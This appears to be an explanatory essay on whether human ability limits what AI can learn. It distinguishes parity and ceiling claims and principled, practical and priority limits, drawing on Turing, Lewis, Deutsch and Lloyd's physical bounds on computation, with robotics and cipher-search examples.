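# Whether human ability is the limit of what AI can learn, and how principled limits differ from practical ones

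## Two claims about human and machine ability

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build computer systems that do what people do with their minds, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a route. Alan Turing and others were already arguing in the 1950s about how capable such systems could become. Two claims are often made together. The first is that a machine with a suitable body could in principle do anything a human can do. The second is that a machine could never learn to do more than humans can. Together they give the familiar view that machines could catch up with people but not surpass them. But the claims are separate, and an argument for one may not support the other.

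The *parity claim* is that an embodied AI can in principle do anything humans can in principle do. An embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a body, as a robot does. The *ceiling claim* is that an AI can learn only what is *human-accessible*, or within reach of humans. A speaker who says "in principle" is ignoring certain shortages, such as shortages of money, memory, or years of life. Two people who ignore different shortages are making different claims, even if they use the same sentence.

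Let H be the set of tasks that humans can do, M the set that embodied AI systems could do, and L the set that AI systems could learn to do. The parity claim is H ⊆ M, meaning that every human task is also a possible machine task. The ceiling claim is L ⊆ H, meaning that every task a machine could learn is also a human one. L is a subset of M, since a system that has learned a task can do it, but neither claim implies the other. A single human task that no possible machine could do would refute the parity claim, though a robot's failure today does not show that such a task exists. The ceiling claim would be false if an AI had learned even one task that humans cannot do.

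*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) includes a similar diagram for knowledge, with one region for what only humans know, one for what only a machine knows, and an overlap. The diagram describes present knowledge, while the parity and ceiling claims are about what the regions could ever contain, which is much harder to establish.

Someone could hold any of four positions without contradiction:

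- Accept both claims. The brain is a physical mechanism that engineers could reproduce, and an AI learns only by absorbing what people have recorded or can check. Machines end up level with people.
- Accept parity and reject the ceiling. Engineers could reproduce whatever the brain does and then add speed, memory and copies. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, come close to this. They think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least where many AI systems work together, though they leave the future of robotics out of their discussion.
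- Reject parity and accept the ceiling. Some human abilities rest on a living body, or on a kind of insight that no machine could have, and an AI can only rearrange what people gave it.
- Reject both. Machines learn things that people never could, while some of what people do stays closed to machines. The two sets overlap and neither contains the other.

### What counts as being able

A *capability* here means success at a stated task, at a stated rate, under stated conditions. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), a standard test of how well the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra handles objects with robot arms, shows how much detail this can require. In one task, a peeled orange segment lies broad side up on a box between two arms, and both grippers start empty. The left arm has to lift the segment between 5 and 20 centimetres, put it back on the same box and let go, without visibly crushing it. Changing the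 height or the starting position would make this a different task, perhaps a much easier one.

The success rate matters as much. Late in 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence tried its robots on a list of household challenges proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, including using a key and washing a greasy pan. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%. The robots can do these tasks if "can" means succeeding about half the time, but not if it means succeeding 99 times in 100. The word also leaves speed unspecified, and Holson's rules let a robot take ten times as long as a person.

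*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A system can therefore have a capability and still fail on a given day because of poor light or a badly worded instruction. A program that prints random digits will sometimes print the right answer to a sum, but it lacks the capability to do arithmetic because it doesn't succeed reliably.

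The conditions should also include the AI's body. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, point out that the same AI would have different abilities in a child-sized robot and in a giant the size of a truck. The parity claim therefore has to cover the range of possible bodies, and one robot's failure can't refute it. Tan and Jaiswal also count an agent in a virtual world as embodied, but the parity claim needs the narrower, physical sense because so many human tasks happen in physical places such as kitchens and hospitals. *A call for embodied AI* (2024) adds that embodied agents should keep learning from the world and the people in it while they act.

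### Which humans, with what tools

"Human-accessible" is incomplete until someone specifies which humans, with what tools and how much time. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with the full breadth of human ability, disagree on which humans set the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, while Genewein and colleagues use roughly the median person. Another scheme, restated in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), has levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) illustrates how odd a "human-level" standard can be. Most people cannot multiply 317 by 913 in their heads, so an AI that failed at it could still pass for human-level, even though most of the same people could work out the answer, 289,421, with a pencil.

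If "human" means one ordinary adult, the ceiling claim is unlikely to be true, because any AI that has learned a single thing the adult cannot do refutes it. The claim also fails, at least in chess, if "human" means the best person alive at each task. AlphaZero, the program that Schut and colleagues studied, taught itself to play at a superhuman level without any human chess knowledge.

Humanity as a whole is a much higher standard. No one person could design and build an airliner from raw ore, but thousands of people with factories do it routinely, and each generation can start from what the last one worked out. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves the word "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms collective human expertise. Genewein and colleagues are more specific, requiring a superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on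 a single problem.

Widening H from the one adult towards all of humanity makes the parity claim harder to satisfy, because machines have more to match, and the ceiling claim easier, because H covers more of what machines learn. If H includes anything humanity could ever do, the ceiling claim becomes empty. As Genewein and colleagues observe, people could always build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem, which would put everything an AI can do within human reach by definition. They rule this out by giving their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010. A ceiling claim worth testing needs a similar restriction, one that allows humanity its instruments and centuries to work in, but not an AI to do the task for it.

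Even then, some knowledge is hard to classify. Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that they could not find in human games. They showed example positions to four top grandmasters, who then became better at solving such positions. People could learn this new knowledge, but it counts as human-accessible only if they may have an AI as their teacher. Learning a few of AlphaZero's concepts is also far from playing as well as AlphaZero.

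Whichever standard of human ability an argument uses, it has to use the same one throughout. Suppose someone defends parity by comparing a robot with one ordinary adult, then defends the ceiling by comparing it with the whole of science. Even if both conclusions are true, it does not follow that machines and humans end up equal in ability, because H means something different in each comparison.

### Doing, learning and being built

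Someone who says "a robot can't do that" may mean that the robot currently can't do the task, that no training would enable it to learn the task, or that nobody has built a robot for the task.

Physical Intelligence's trials show the difference between limits that training can overcome and limits that it cannot. One of Holson's challenges was to hang up a dress shirt that starts inside out. The company judged this physically impossible for its robot because the gripper is too wide to fit inside the sleeve, and no amount of training would help unless someone changed the gripper. Turning a sock inside out was also awkward for that gripper, yet the robot learned to do it from about eight hours of data. An observer who saw that the robot could not turn a sock before the company collected this data would have been wrong to conclude that it could not learn.

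A pocket calculator, by contrast, multiplies faster than any person because its makers designed it to, not because it learned. Its speed is therefore not evidence against the ceiling claim, which is about learning. Under the parity claim, a machine can get its ability by design, by training or by a mixture of the two. Neither claim implies that anyone will build the machine in question. A machine may lack an ability because of a law of mathematics or physics, the state of present methods, or a decision to spend the money elsewhere, and we cannot tell which from the absence alone.

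The part of an AI system that learns, called the model, is a program with a very large number of adjustable settings. Present systems learn in two main ways, one of which is learning from examples. The training procedure compares the model's output with a recorded example, adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn this way to continue text that people have written, and robots can learn this way from recorded movements.

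In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, something scores the results, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with the outcome of each game as the score. *RL-100* (2025) applied the method to real robots, and one of its tasks was to make orange juice. Placing the halved orange counted as a success if it sat stably on the juicer's filter.

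Many systems use both methods, and earlier learning makes later learning easier. When Physical Intelligence trained a standard model on its task data without first training it on a large body of robot data, the model completed none of the challenges.

So learning from examples requires records, and learning by trial requires a *verifier*, meaning anything that can signal to the learner whether it succeeded. The ceiling claim does not follow from these requirements just because people can supply both. Some records are not composed by anyone, such as the atmospheric measurements a weather model can learn from. A verifier can also score a task without being able to do it, as the rules of chess determine who has won without supplying good moves.

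### Three test cases

Most adults can peel an orange, so the task cannot refute the ceiling claim. It tests parity, and it is harder than it looks. Holson made it a gold-medal challenge in IEEE Spectrum's *humanoid robot olympics*, with no external tools allowed, because the fingertips have to combine high force with high precision. Physical Intelligence found it impossible with its gripper and managed it with a tool, which it acknowledged was against the rules. Holson reports in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that robots completed nearly all the challenges on his original list within three months, well over a year sooner than he had expected, but peeling an orange without a tool was one of the few still unclaimed when he published his second list. He also told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do. A failure at this task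 is hard to interpret, because the cause may be the robot's hand, its training, or developers' lack of interest in the task.

Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Some programs are easy to judge. One that prints a line and ends will stop, and one that counts upwards for ever will not. Others are much harder. Suppose a short program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and halts if it finds one. Deciding whether it stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which went unsolved for more than 250 years. Turing's proof counts against the parity claim only if some human could judge every program correctly, given unlimited time and paper. Whether one could depends on what the claim means by "human" and "in principle".

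It is hard even to define the task of comforting a grieving friend. Success might mean that the friend sleeps better and feels less alone, which a researcher could measure. Or it might mean that the friend was comforted by someone who also knew the dead person, or who has also lost somebody, in which case who gives the comfort is part of the task. Aberystwyth University's *Why AI can't ever reach its full potential without a physical body* (2020) argues that agents understand one another through shared components of experience, so social AI would need a body. *A call for embodied AI* criticizes language models for lacking a "grounded sense of care". If either is right, the question is whether a robot's body and history could supply what is missing.

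Grief also raises the question of whether a machine has feelings, which the parity and ceiling claims leave aside. Both claims are about performance, that is, what a system gets done and how reliably. The philosopher John Searle drew a similar distinction between "weak AI", the view that a machine can act intelligently, and "strong AI", the view that it could have a mind. A machine that comforted the friend without feeling anything would count as a success on both the parity and ceiling claims, unless the task is defined to require feeling, which would change the question from performance to experience.

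## Principled, practical and priority limits

People say that robots can't peel an orange with their hands, and that a computer program can't decide, for every program, whether that program will stop. The first statement may be out of date next year, while the second is a theorem. They sound alike because people say "can't" without saying which facts they are treating as fixed.

The philosopher David Lewis illustrated this with Finnish in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). An ape can't speak Finnish, he wrote, because its larynx and nervous system rule it out. Lewis's own didn't, so in that sense he could, but he warned readers not to take him to Helsinki as their interpreter because he had never learned the language. On his account, something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines, often imprecisely, which facts count. Taking more facts into account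 can turn a "can" into a "can't", but never the reverse.

Lewis described a time traveller, Tim, who goes back to 1920 and lies in wait to shoot his grandfather in 1921. Tim can kill him in the sense that he has a good rifle and a clear shot, but he can't given that his grandfather died in bed in 1957. Lewis thought both statements were true, relative to different sets of facts, and that the mistake was to "waver" between the two sets and announce a contradiction. Arguments about AI often make this mistake. Two people don't yet disagree if one says that a robot can peel an orange because no law of nature prevents it, and the other says that it can't because no existing robot manages it.

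The linguist Angelika Kratzer built a similar idea into the meanings of "must" and "can". In *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean*, Kratzer (1977) proposed that "must" means that something follows from a set of premises, and "can" means that it is compatible with them. Speakers sometimes name the premises ("in view of what the law provides, he must go to jail") but usually leave the listener to guess. The definitions fail if the premises contradict each other, because everything then follows from them and nothing is compatible with them. Kratzer spent the second half of the paper on that problem.

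Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it, since someone could wake up fluent without contradiction. A generalisation about how people acquire languages rules this out, so the list has to include some laws as well as particular facts. The same applies to machines. A gripper's width rules out a task only together with the laws that stop a wide object from fitting into a narrow sleeve.

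### What each kind of limit holds fixed

A task faces a *principled limit* if logic, mathematics and the laws of physics together rule it out. No amount of effort, money or invention would remove such a limit. A task faces a *practical limit* if it is compatible with all of these but can't be done with the methods, hardware and data that exist today. Invention could remove this kind of limit. A task faces a *priority limit* if known methods and available resources would be enough, but people are currently using their money, data and effort for something else.

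P₀, P₁ and P₂ are the sets of tasks compatible with the three lists, ordered from the shortest list to the longest. Each list contains the one before it, so P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀. A missing capability gets its label from the shortest list that excludes it. Missing data can be either a practical or a priority limit. It is a priority limit if a team with microphones and a budget could record the data, and a practical one if no known method could collect them.

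Saying that something is possible "in principle" means ignoring some limits, but the phrase doesn't specify how many. Ignoring a shortage, such as of time or memory, is an *idealisation*, and it is common even in exact subjects. Any real computer would run out of memory on some programs, but computer scientists call an ordinary computer universal because it could run any program if somebody added memory whenever it was needed. The physicist David Deutsch (2012) notes in *Constructor Theory* that no computer would be universal if the definition of a task included limits on time and memory. The idealisation is harmless as long as it applies to both the human and the machine, so if we assume unlimited memory for the machine, we should assume unlimited paper for the human.

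Deutsch calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) states the definition in terms of both accuracy and reliability. Perfection is impossible because random heat motion always leaves some chance of error. A principled limit therefore prevents both people and robots from succeeding every time, but it may not prevent them from succeeding 99.99% of the time.

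### Six cases

| Case | Kind of limit | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A program that decides halting for all programs | Principled | Nothing |
| A signal faster than light | Principled | Nothing, if relativity is correct |
| A single-layer network computing "exclusive or" | Principled for that design | Nothing, but a second layer avoids it |
| A robot that peels any orange | Practical, on present evidence | Better hands and training |
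| Speech recognition for a language with few speakers | Usually priority | Paying for recordings and transcripts |
| A robot for a task done ten times a year | Priority, if known methods suffice | Someone willing to pay for it |

The limit on signal speed is less secure than the limit on halting because it rests on physics rather than mathematics. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, argues that no proof is better than its assumptions, and that nobody can verify that a physical theory describes the world exactly. She wants physicists to say that faster-than-light travel is impossible "to our best current knowledge". *Hypercomputation*, a study of imagined machines more powerful than ordinary computers, observes that Newton's physics allowed travel at any speed. A physicist in 1850 would therefore have had good reason to call the limit on signal speed practical.

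Calude and Svozil (2009), in *Is Feasibility in Physics Limited by Fantasy Alone?*, claim that a device using quantum randomness could get past the halting barrier too. *Hypercomputation* finds that the resources such machines would need are implausible, some on logical grounds and some on physical ones. Even if Calude and Svozil are right, their device would not be a computer program, so the first row of the table would still hold.

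"Exclusive or" is the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A single-layer network multiplies the inputs by two weights, a and b, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold t. When both inputs are 0, the output should be 0, so t must be at least 0. When only one input is 1, the output should be 1, so a and b must each be greater than t. Since t is at least 0, a + b must also be greater than t. But when both inputs are 1, the output should be 0, which requires a + b to be no greater than t. No choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four conditions, so training can't make the network compute this function.

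A network with another layer can compute exclusive or. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output unit switches on when the first is on and the second is off. The limit on networks without that layer is as strict as the one on halting, but it applies only to that design, so it doesn't show that neural networks in general can't compute exclusive or.

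Peeling an orange is harder to classify. People do it, so no law of physics forbids it. They also sometimes fail, so a fairer standard for "any orange" would be the success rate of a practised adult. Physical Intelligence's robot needed a tool because of its gripper, which suggests a practical limit. But if a company with better robot hands could manage it after a few weeks' work, the limit was one of priority, and an outsider could not have known that.

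Speech recognition works well for widely spoken languages. Developers could apply the same methods to a language with 50,000 speakers if someone paid for the recordings, so the limit there is one of priority. If a language has only three elderly speakers, they may not be able to produce as much speech as present methods need. The limit is then practical until someone invents a method that learns from less. If the last speaker has died and no trace of the sounds survives, no invention could recover them, and the limit is principled. The same missing capability can therefore move from priority to practical to principled while the language goes unrecorded.

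The likely obstacle to building a robot that would work ten times a year is that the savings would never cover the cost of engineering it. This assumes that existing methods could do the job. If the task were peeling oranges for an annual fair, the robot would also face a practical limit, so money alone would not be enough.

### Deutsch's dichotomy

Deutsch has argued that only one of these boundaries is fundamental. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that *Travelling at the speed of light* quotes at length, he claims that any conceivable physical transformation is achievable given the right knowledge, unless the laws of nature forbid it.

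Deutsch starts by supposing that there is a transformation that no law of nature forbids but that nobody could ever bring about, whatever they knew. Its permanent absence would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch says that all regularities in nature have explanations, and that the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. A law would therefore forbid the transformation, which contradicts the starting assumption.

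The argument depends on the premise that every regularity has an explanation. Deutsch accepts that it will be an accident that some things never happen, and in *Constructor Theory* he says that such an accident would not make a task impossible. He denies only that there could be an obstacle that no possible knowledge would overcome and no law explains. Someone who thinks the universe contains brute facts, which have no explanation, can reject the premise, and the argument gives them little reason to change their mind.

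*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises a different worry, that the claim sounds like a tautology: if we know how to solve a problem, we know how to solve it. That is a little unfair, because the claim does rule out any barrier other than a law of nature or a lack of knowledge. But it is less informative than it first appears. *Constructor Theory* describes a lack of knowledge or wealth as a "parochial" obstacle. Practical limits are mostly a lack of knowledge and priority limits mostly a lack of allotted wealth, so both fall in the same half of the dichotomy, which groups the robot that nobody has bothered to build with machines that nobody knows how to build.

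### Finite but unreachable costs

A cipher with a 256-bit key shows how much the distinction between principled and practical limits leaves open. There are 2^256 possible keys, or about 10^77. A computer that tried 10^21 keys a second would need about 10^56 seconds to try them all, roughly 10^38 times the age of the universe. Yet trying every key is a simple, finite procedure that is certain to find the right one given enough time.

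Deutsch's claim is true of this case in one sense, but unhelpful. The knowledge needed is the key to the code, and anyone who has it can read the message almost at once. The difficulty is getting the key. A better test is whether any machine could work through all the keys, starting with only the coded message. Deutsch's wording allows for this test, since it covers transformations "in a given time with given resources". Once we state the time and resources, we can sometimes use physics to answer the question.

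In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast any computer could run. A system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is a very small constant from quantum mechanics. A one-kilogram computer that turned all its mass into usable energy could therefore perform at most about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because it also divides the energy among them.

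Even if testing a key took only one operation, Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would need about 2 × 10^26 seconds to try every key, some 500 million times the age of the universe. Trying all the keys with one kilogram of matter in the time since the Big Bang is therefore impossible in principle, and no future engineer could do it unless the physics is wrong.

But a computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the same limit, would try every key in about 36 seconds. Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, without being converted into energy, could perform about 10^40 operations a second. At that rate, a computer with the Earth's mass would take about 60,000 years. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd estimates that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations so far, far more than the 10^77 needed for the search. By his generous estimate,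 all man-made computers had performed around 10^31 operations by 2001.

The energy needed to erase information does not rule out the search in principle. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules as heat, so erasing a single bit for each key would release more energy than the mass of a billion suns contains. But Lloyd points out that this minimum applies only to operations that lose information, and that a computer can in principle do all its work with reversible operations, which lose none. Real machines make errors, however, and correcting them produces heat. Even with fewer than one error in 10^10 operations, the one-kilogram laptop would need about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the sun.

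Nobody has shown that the limit on a 256-bit search is principled if the supply of matter is unlimited. The limit is therefore practical under the definitions used here, but that label could wrongly suggest that engineers will overcome it in twenty years. Lloyd's figures are upper bounds, and he warns that even ingenious designers may never reach them. Some other law might also prevent anyone from controlling a planet-sized computer at a billion degrees. Stating the resources assumed along with the limit avoids most of the confusion. This is unnecessary for a 512-bit key, because its 10^154 possibilities exceed the number of operations the universe can have performed since it began.

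Without a stated limit on resources, there is no sharp line between a very demanding task and an impossible one. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) traces the problem through the philosophy of mathematics. Paul Bernays observed in 1935 that an expression such as 67^(257^729) has no concrete meaning for anyone who has to calculate. Michael Dummett later objected to any attempt to mark off the feasible numbers, arguing that if a number n is feasible then surely n + 1 is too, and by small steps every number becomes feasible, which is absurd.

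Computer scientists usually look instead at how computing time grows with the size of the input. Under the Cobham-Edmonds thesis, which Ladha and colleagues examine, a problem is feasible if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. Trying every key fails this test, since each extra bit doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more bits, and the person choosing the key can add ten bits with almost no extra effort. Faster hardware weakens many practical limits, but it makes little difference to this one. For this reason, Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that how efficiently something can be computed is a philosophical question as well as a practical one.

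These figures all assume trying every key, but there may be quicker ways to read the message. A mathematician might find a flaw in the cipher. A large quantum computer could in theory search the keys in about 10^38 steps, which would take several billion years at 10^21 steps a second. Nobody has proved that much faster methods don't exist. Checking a key is easy, and nobody knows whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. This is P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

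Deutsch himself has used "in principle" for limits on time and resources. In *Better late than never*, Aaronson quotes a line from Deutsch's earlier book *The Fabric of Reality*, which says that quantum computers can perform computations that no human mathematician will ever be capable of, "even in principle". A mathematician with unlimited time and paper could carry out the same computations by hand, so the claim is defensible only if "in principle" means with human lifespans or the size of the universe held fixed. Aaronson complains that writers who talk this way make claims about computational complexity without acknowledging it.

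### Two common errors

Something can be possible even if nobody has done it. Lewis remarks that people often try and fail at things they are able to do, since success can take luck as well as ability. Hossenfelder makes a similar point about whole fields of research. A long period without progress could be due to a missing idea or missing data, so it never proves that a limit is fundamental. She adds that believing in a limit can make it last, because people stop trying.

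Calude and Svozil give two examples of supposed impossibilities that people overcame. Nuclear reactions can turn mercury into gold, as the alchemists hoped, and antibiotics cure plague, which doctors a century earlier could not treat. They conclude that limits come only from a lack of imagination, but their examples can't support that because they picked only successes. Inventors have also tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, without success.

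Establishing a principled limit requires a reason why every possible attempt would fail. Deutsch imagines two explanations of why a perpetual motion machine won't run: an axle exerts too little torque on a wheel, and the machine would violate a conservation law. Both are true, but an inventor who knew only about the axle might spend years replacing it. Most explanations of why a robot failed are like the first one, in that they apply only to a particular attempt.

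The opposite error is to infer that something will be done because no law forbids it. *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* (2023), summarising Deutsch's theory, states that a possible task is not guaranteed to occur. For example, physicists are confident that no law forbids a simple fusion reactor, so Deutsch concludes, in a passage included in sive.rs' *The Beginning of Infinity*, that it can only be a matter of knowing how. An investor can't tell from this whether finding that knowledge will take five years or five hundred, or whether anyone will keep funding the search.

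Forecasts from past trends have the same weakness. Lloyd noted in 2000 that if computers kept improving at the same rate for two more decades, they would process information at the scale of single atoms. But he saw no particular reason for the trend to continue, because it was "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". More than 25 years later, ordinary computers still use many atoms to store each bit, although no law of physics requires them to.

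## The argument that a machine can do whatever a human can

The usual argument for parity starts from physics rather than from anything computers have achieved so far. It has three premises:

1. Humans are physical systems, and physical processes produce everything they do.
2. Whatever one physical system does, another suitably built system could also do.
3. No law of nature prevents people from building such a system artificially.

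If all three are true, no principled limit keeps an embodied AI from any human ability. The argument applies to groups as well as to individuals. A hospital is a physical system too, so engineers who could build machines to match every member of staff could in principle build a system to match the whole hospital.

The first premise implies that nothing outside physics, such as a soul, changes what the body does. It could have been false, and Turing (1950) took that possibility seriously. He thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming", and he wrote that if telepathy were real, the idea that our bodies obey only laws like the known laws of physics would be one of the first we would have to give up. That evidence has not held up, and neuroscientists have found nothing in the behaviour of neurons that requires a non-physical cause. Philosophers who believe that conscious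 experience is something over and above the physical can still accept the premise, as long as they don't think experience affects neurons in ways that physics can't account for.

The second premise depends on what counts as doing the same thing. A heart and a mechanical pump both move blood, though they share no parts. Similarly, parity requires a machine to match human performance, but not to use the same internal process.

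Turing answered the objection that a digital computer, which moves between separate states, can't imitate a nervous system, which varies continuously. He compared the nervous system to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. If someone asked the analyser for the value of π, a digital computer could not predict exactly what it would print. But the computer could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, holding a conversation as well as a particular person does is much easier than predicting that person's next sentence.

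The third premise has a trivial reading. A body assembled cell by cell to match a human one would do what humans do, but few people would call it an AI. The premise becomes interesting when the builders may use other materials, but then they have to explain why the change of material doesn't affect performance. Three common answers are to copy the brain's organisation, simulate its physics, or train a machine until it can do the tasks.

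### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation means building a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", as the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts it. Engineers would have to record the brain's activity, map its structure, and run the resulting model with a body. They would not have to know how the brain produces intelligence, just as a scribe can copy a letter in a language he can't read.

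It is hard to know how much detail a brain emulation needs. A program can imitate a 1980s games console by reproducing what its chips do, without simulating electrons, because the chips' designers made sure that small differences in voltage wouldn't matter. Nobody designed the brain that way, so although a model of which neurons connect and when they fire may be enough, it may also need to include the chemistry inside each cell. If there is no level below which the details stop mattering, emulation would mean simulating the brain molecule by molecule. People keep their abilities while their molecules move about at random, so the exact position of each molecule probably doesn't matter. But a small dose of a drug can disrupt thought, so a model that left out chemistry altogether might miss something important.

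Researchers have made progress since Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for brain emulation in 2008. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, now reproduce some of its behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce known circuit dynamics. But no method has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, spike by spike, and the human brain has around 86 billion neurons. These are practical limits, and nobody knows whether the approach will still work at that size.

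Even a perfect emulation would match only the person whose brain it copied, and only if it had a body as good as theirs. An emulated violinist could not perform surgery. Emulation also gives little reason to reject the claim that human ability limits what AI can learn. The copy would start at the original's level, and engineers would have to change it or run it much faster before it could learn things that no human could.

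### Simulating the physics

A more abstract version of the argument avoids the question of how much detail to simulate by assuming that everything is simulated. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) set this version out clearly in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, although they reject it.

The argument builds on the Church-Turing thesis, which states that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can compute anything that an idealised person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. The thesis covers only such procedures, so it doesn't imply anything about brains. In 1985 Deutsch proposed a physical counterpart, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It states that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Deutsch showed that ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems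 in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which can.

Suppose, then, that the brain is a finitely realisable physical system. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system changes over a time t according to

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy and how its parts interact. Applying U(t) to the state at the start gives the state at time t. If the principle is correct, a universal quantum computer could carry out this calculation for a brain to any precision, and no principled limit would prevent the simulation.

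The memory and time needed depend greatly on the type of computer. An ordinary computer needs up to 2^n numbers to describe the quantum state of n particles that each have two possible states. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10^90 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a brain contains about 10^26 particles. A quantum computer represents quantum states with quantum parts, so the number of parts it needs is roughly proportional to the number of particles. An ordinary computer could still approximate the result to any accuracy, but only if "in principle" includes unlimited memory and time.

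A simulated brain that controls a robot also has to run fast enough to respond to events around it. A robot whose brain took an hour to simulate one second of thought might write a good poem, but it could not catch a ball. Turing likewise called digital computers universal only if they had enough speed and storage.

This version also doesn't explain how anyone would find the Hamiltonian and the starting state. If the principle holds, the right program is among all possible programs, much as the right key to a cipher is among all possible keys.

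### Training a child machine

Turing favoured a route that requires neither a scan nor a complete physical description. He was considering how to make a computer play the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a computer from a person by exchanging written messages. He guessed that the computer would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", so he wanted a faster method.

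He suggested programming a machine with a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be quicker than evolution because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could choose a change to fix it, instead of waiting for a random one.

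The machine would learn partly from rewards and punishments, as in reinforcement learning. Turing noticed that this is slow. If the teacher has no other means of communicating, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted the machine to take instruction in language as well.

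Turing thought some readers might object that a computer can't really learn because its rules are fixed. He replied that learning changes only the less fundamental rules and leaves the others fixed. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, under which Congress can change ordinary laws while the procedure for making them stays the same.

Training requires a starting program that can learn, enough experience, and some way of scoring the results. Nobody has proved that any feasible combination of these would produce every human ability. The best evidence that one could is evolution, which produced human intelligence without a designer who understood what intelligence was. But we can infer little about the odds from this one success. Intelligent observers exist only where intelligence has evolved, so we would see a success whether it evolves easily or almost never. Evolution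 also took billions of years and a planet full of organisms.

Some defenders of this argument cite a mathematical result about neural networks. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and two colleagues, proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded range of inputs as closely as required, if the layer has enough units. The later version that Landgrebe and Smith cite holds for units that compute any continuous function other than a polynomial. Polynomial units fail because the sum of polynomials of degree three, for example, never has a higher degree, no matter how many units the layer has.

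The universal approximation theorem implies that if intelligent behaviour is a function from what a system senses to what it does, some neural network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, but they point out that the theorem doesn't show that training on finite data would find the right settings. It also applies only to a fixed function with bounded inputs, while the world is open-ended and keeps changing. They doubt that intelligent behaviour is a stable function at all.

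Turing's conclusion was narrower than the claim that a machine can do whatever a human can. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", and he thought a child machine could learn without legs or perhaps even eyes. He also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and that if he had, he wouldn't have spent so long pointing out the mistakes in opposing arguments.

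### "A machine can never do X"

Many of the objections Turing answered have the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X include having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

Turing observed that people who claim a machine could never do some particular thing rarely offer support for the claim. He suspected that they had seen machines that were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children, most of whom decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. Many of the limitations, including the lack of variety in behaviour that critics complained about, came from the tiny amount of storage that machines had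 at the time.

Turing answered some of the supposed inabilities separately. He wrote that a machine might be made to enjoy strawberries and cream, but that any attempt to do it would be "idiotic". This is a priority limit, because in his view the obstacle was that nobody had a good reason to try. He still thought the inability mattered somewhat, because a machine that can't share such pleasures may find it harder to make friends with people.

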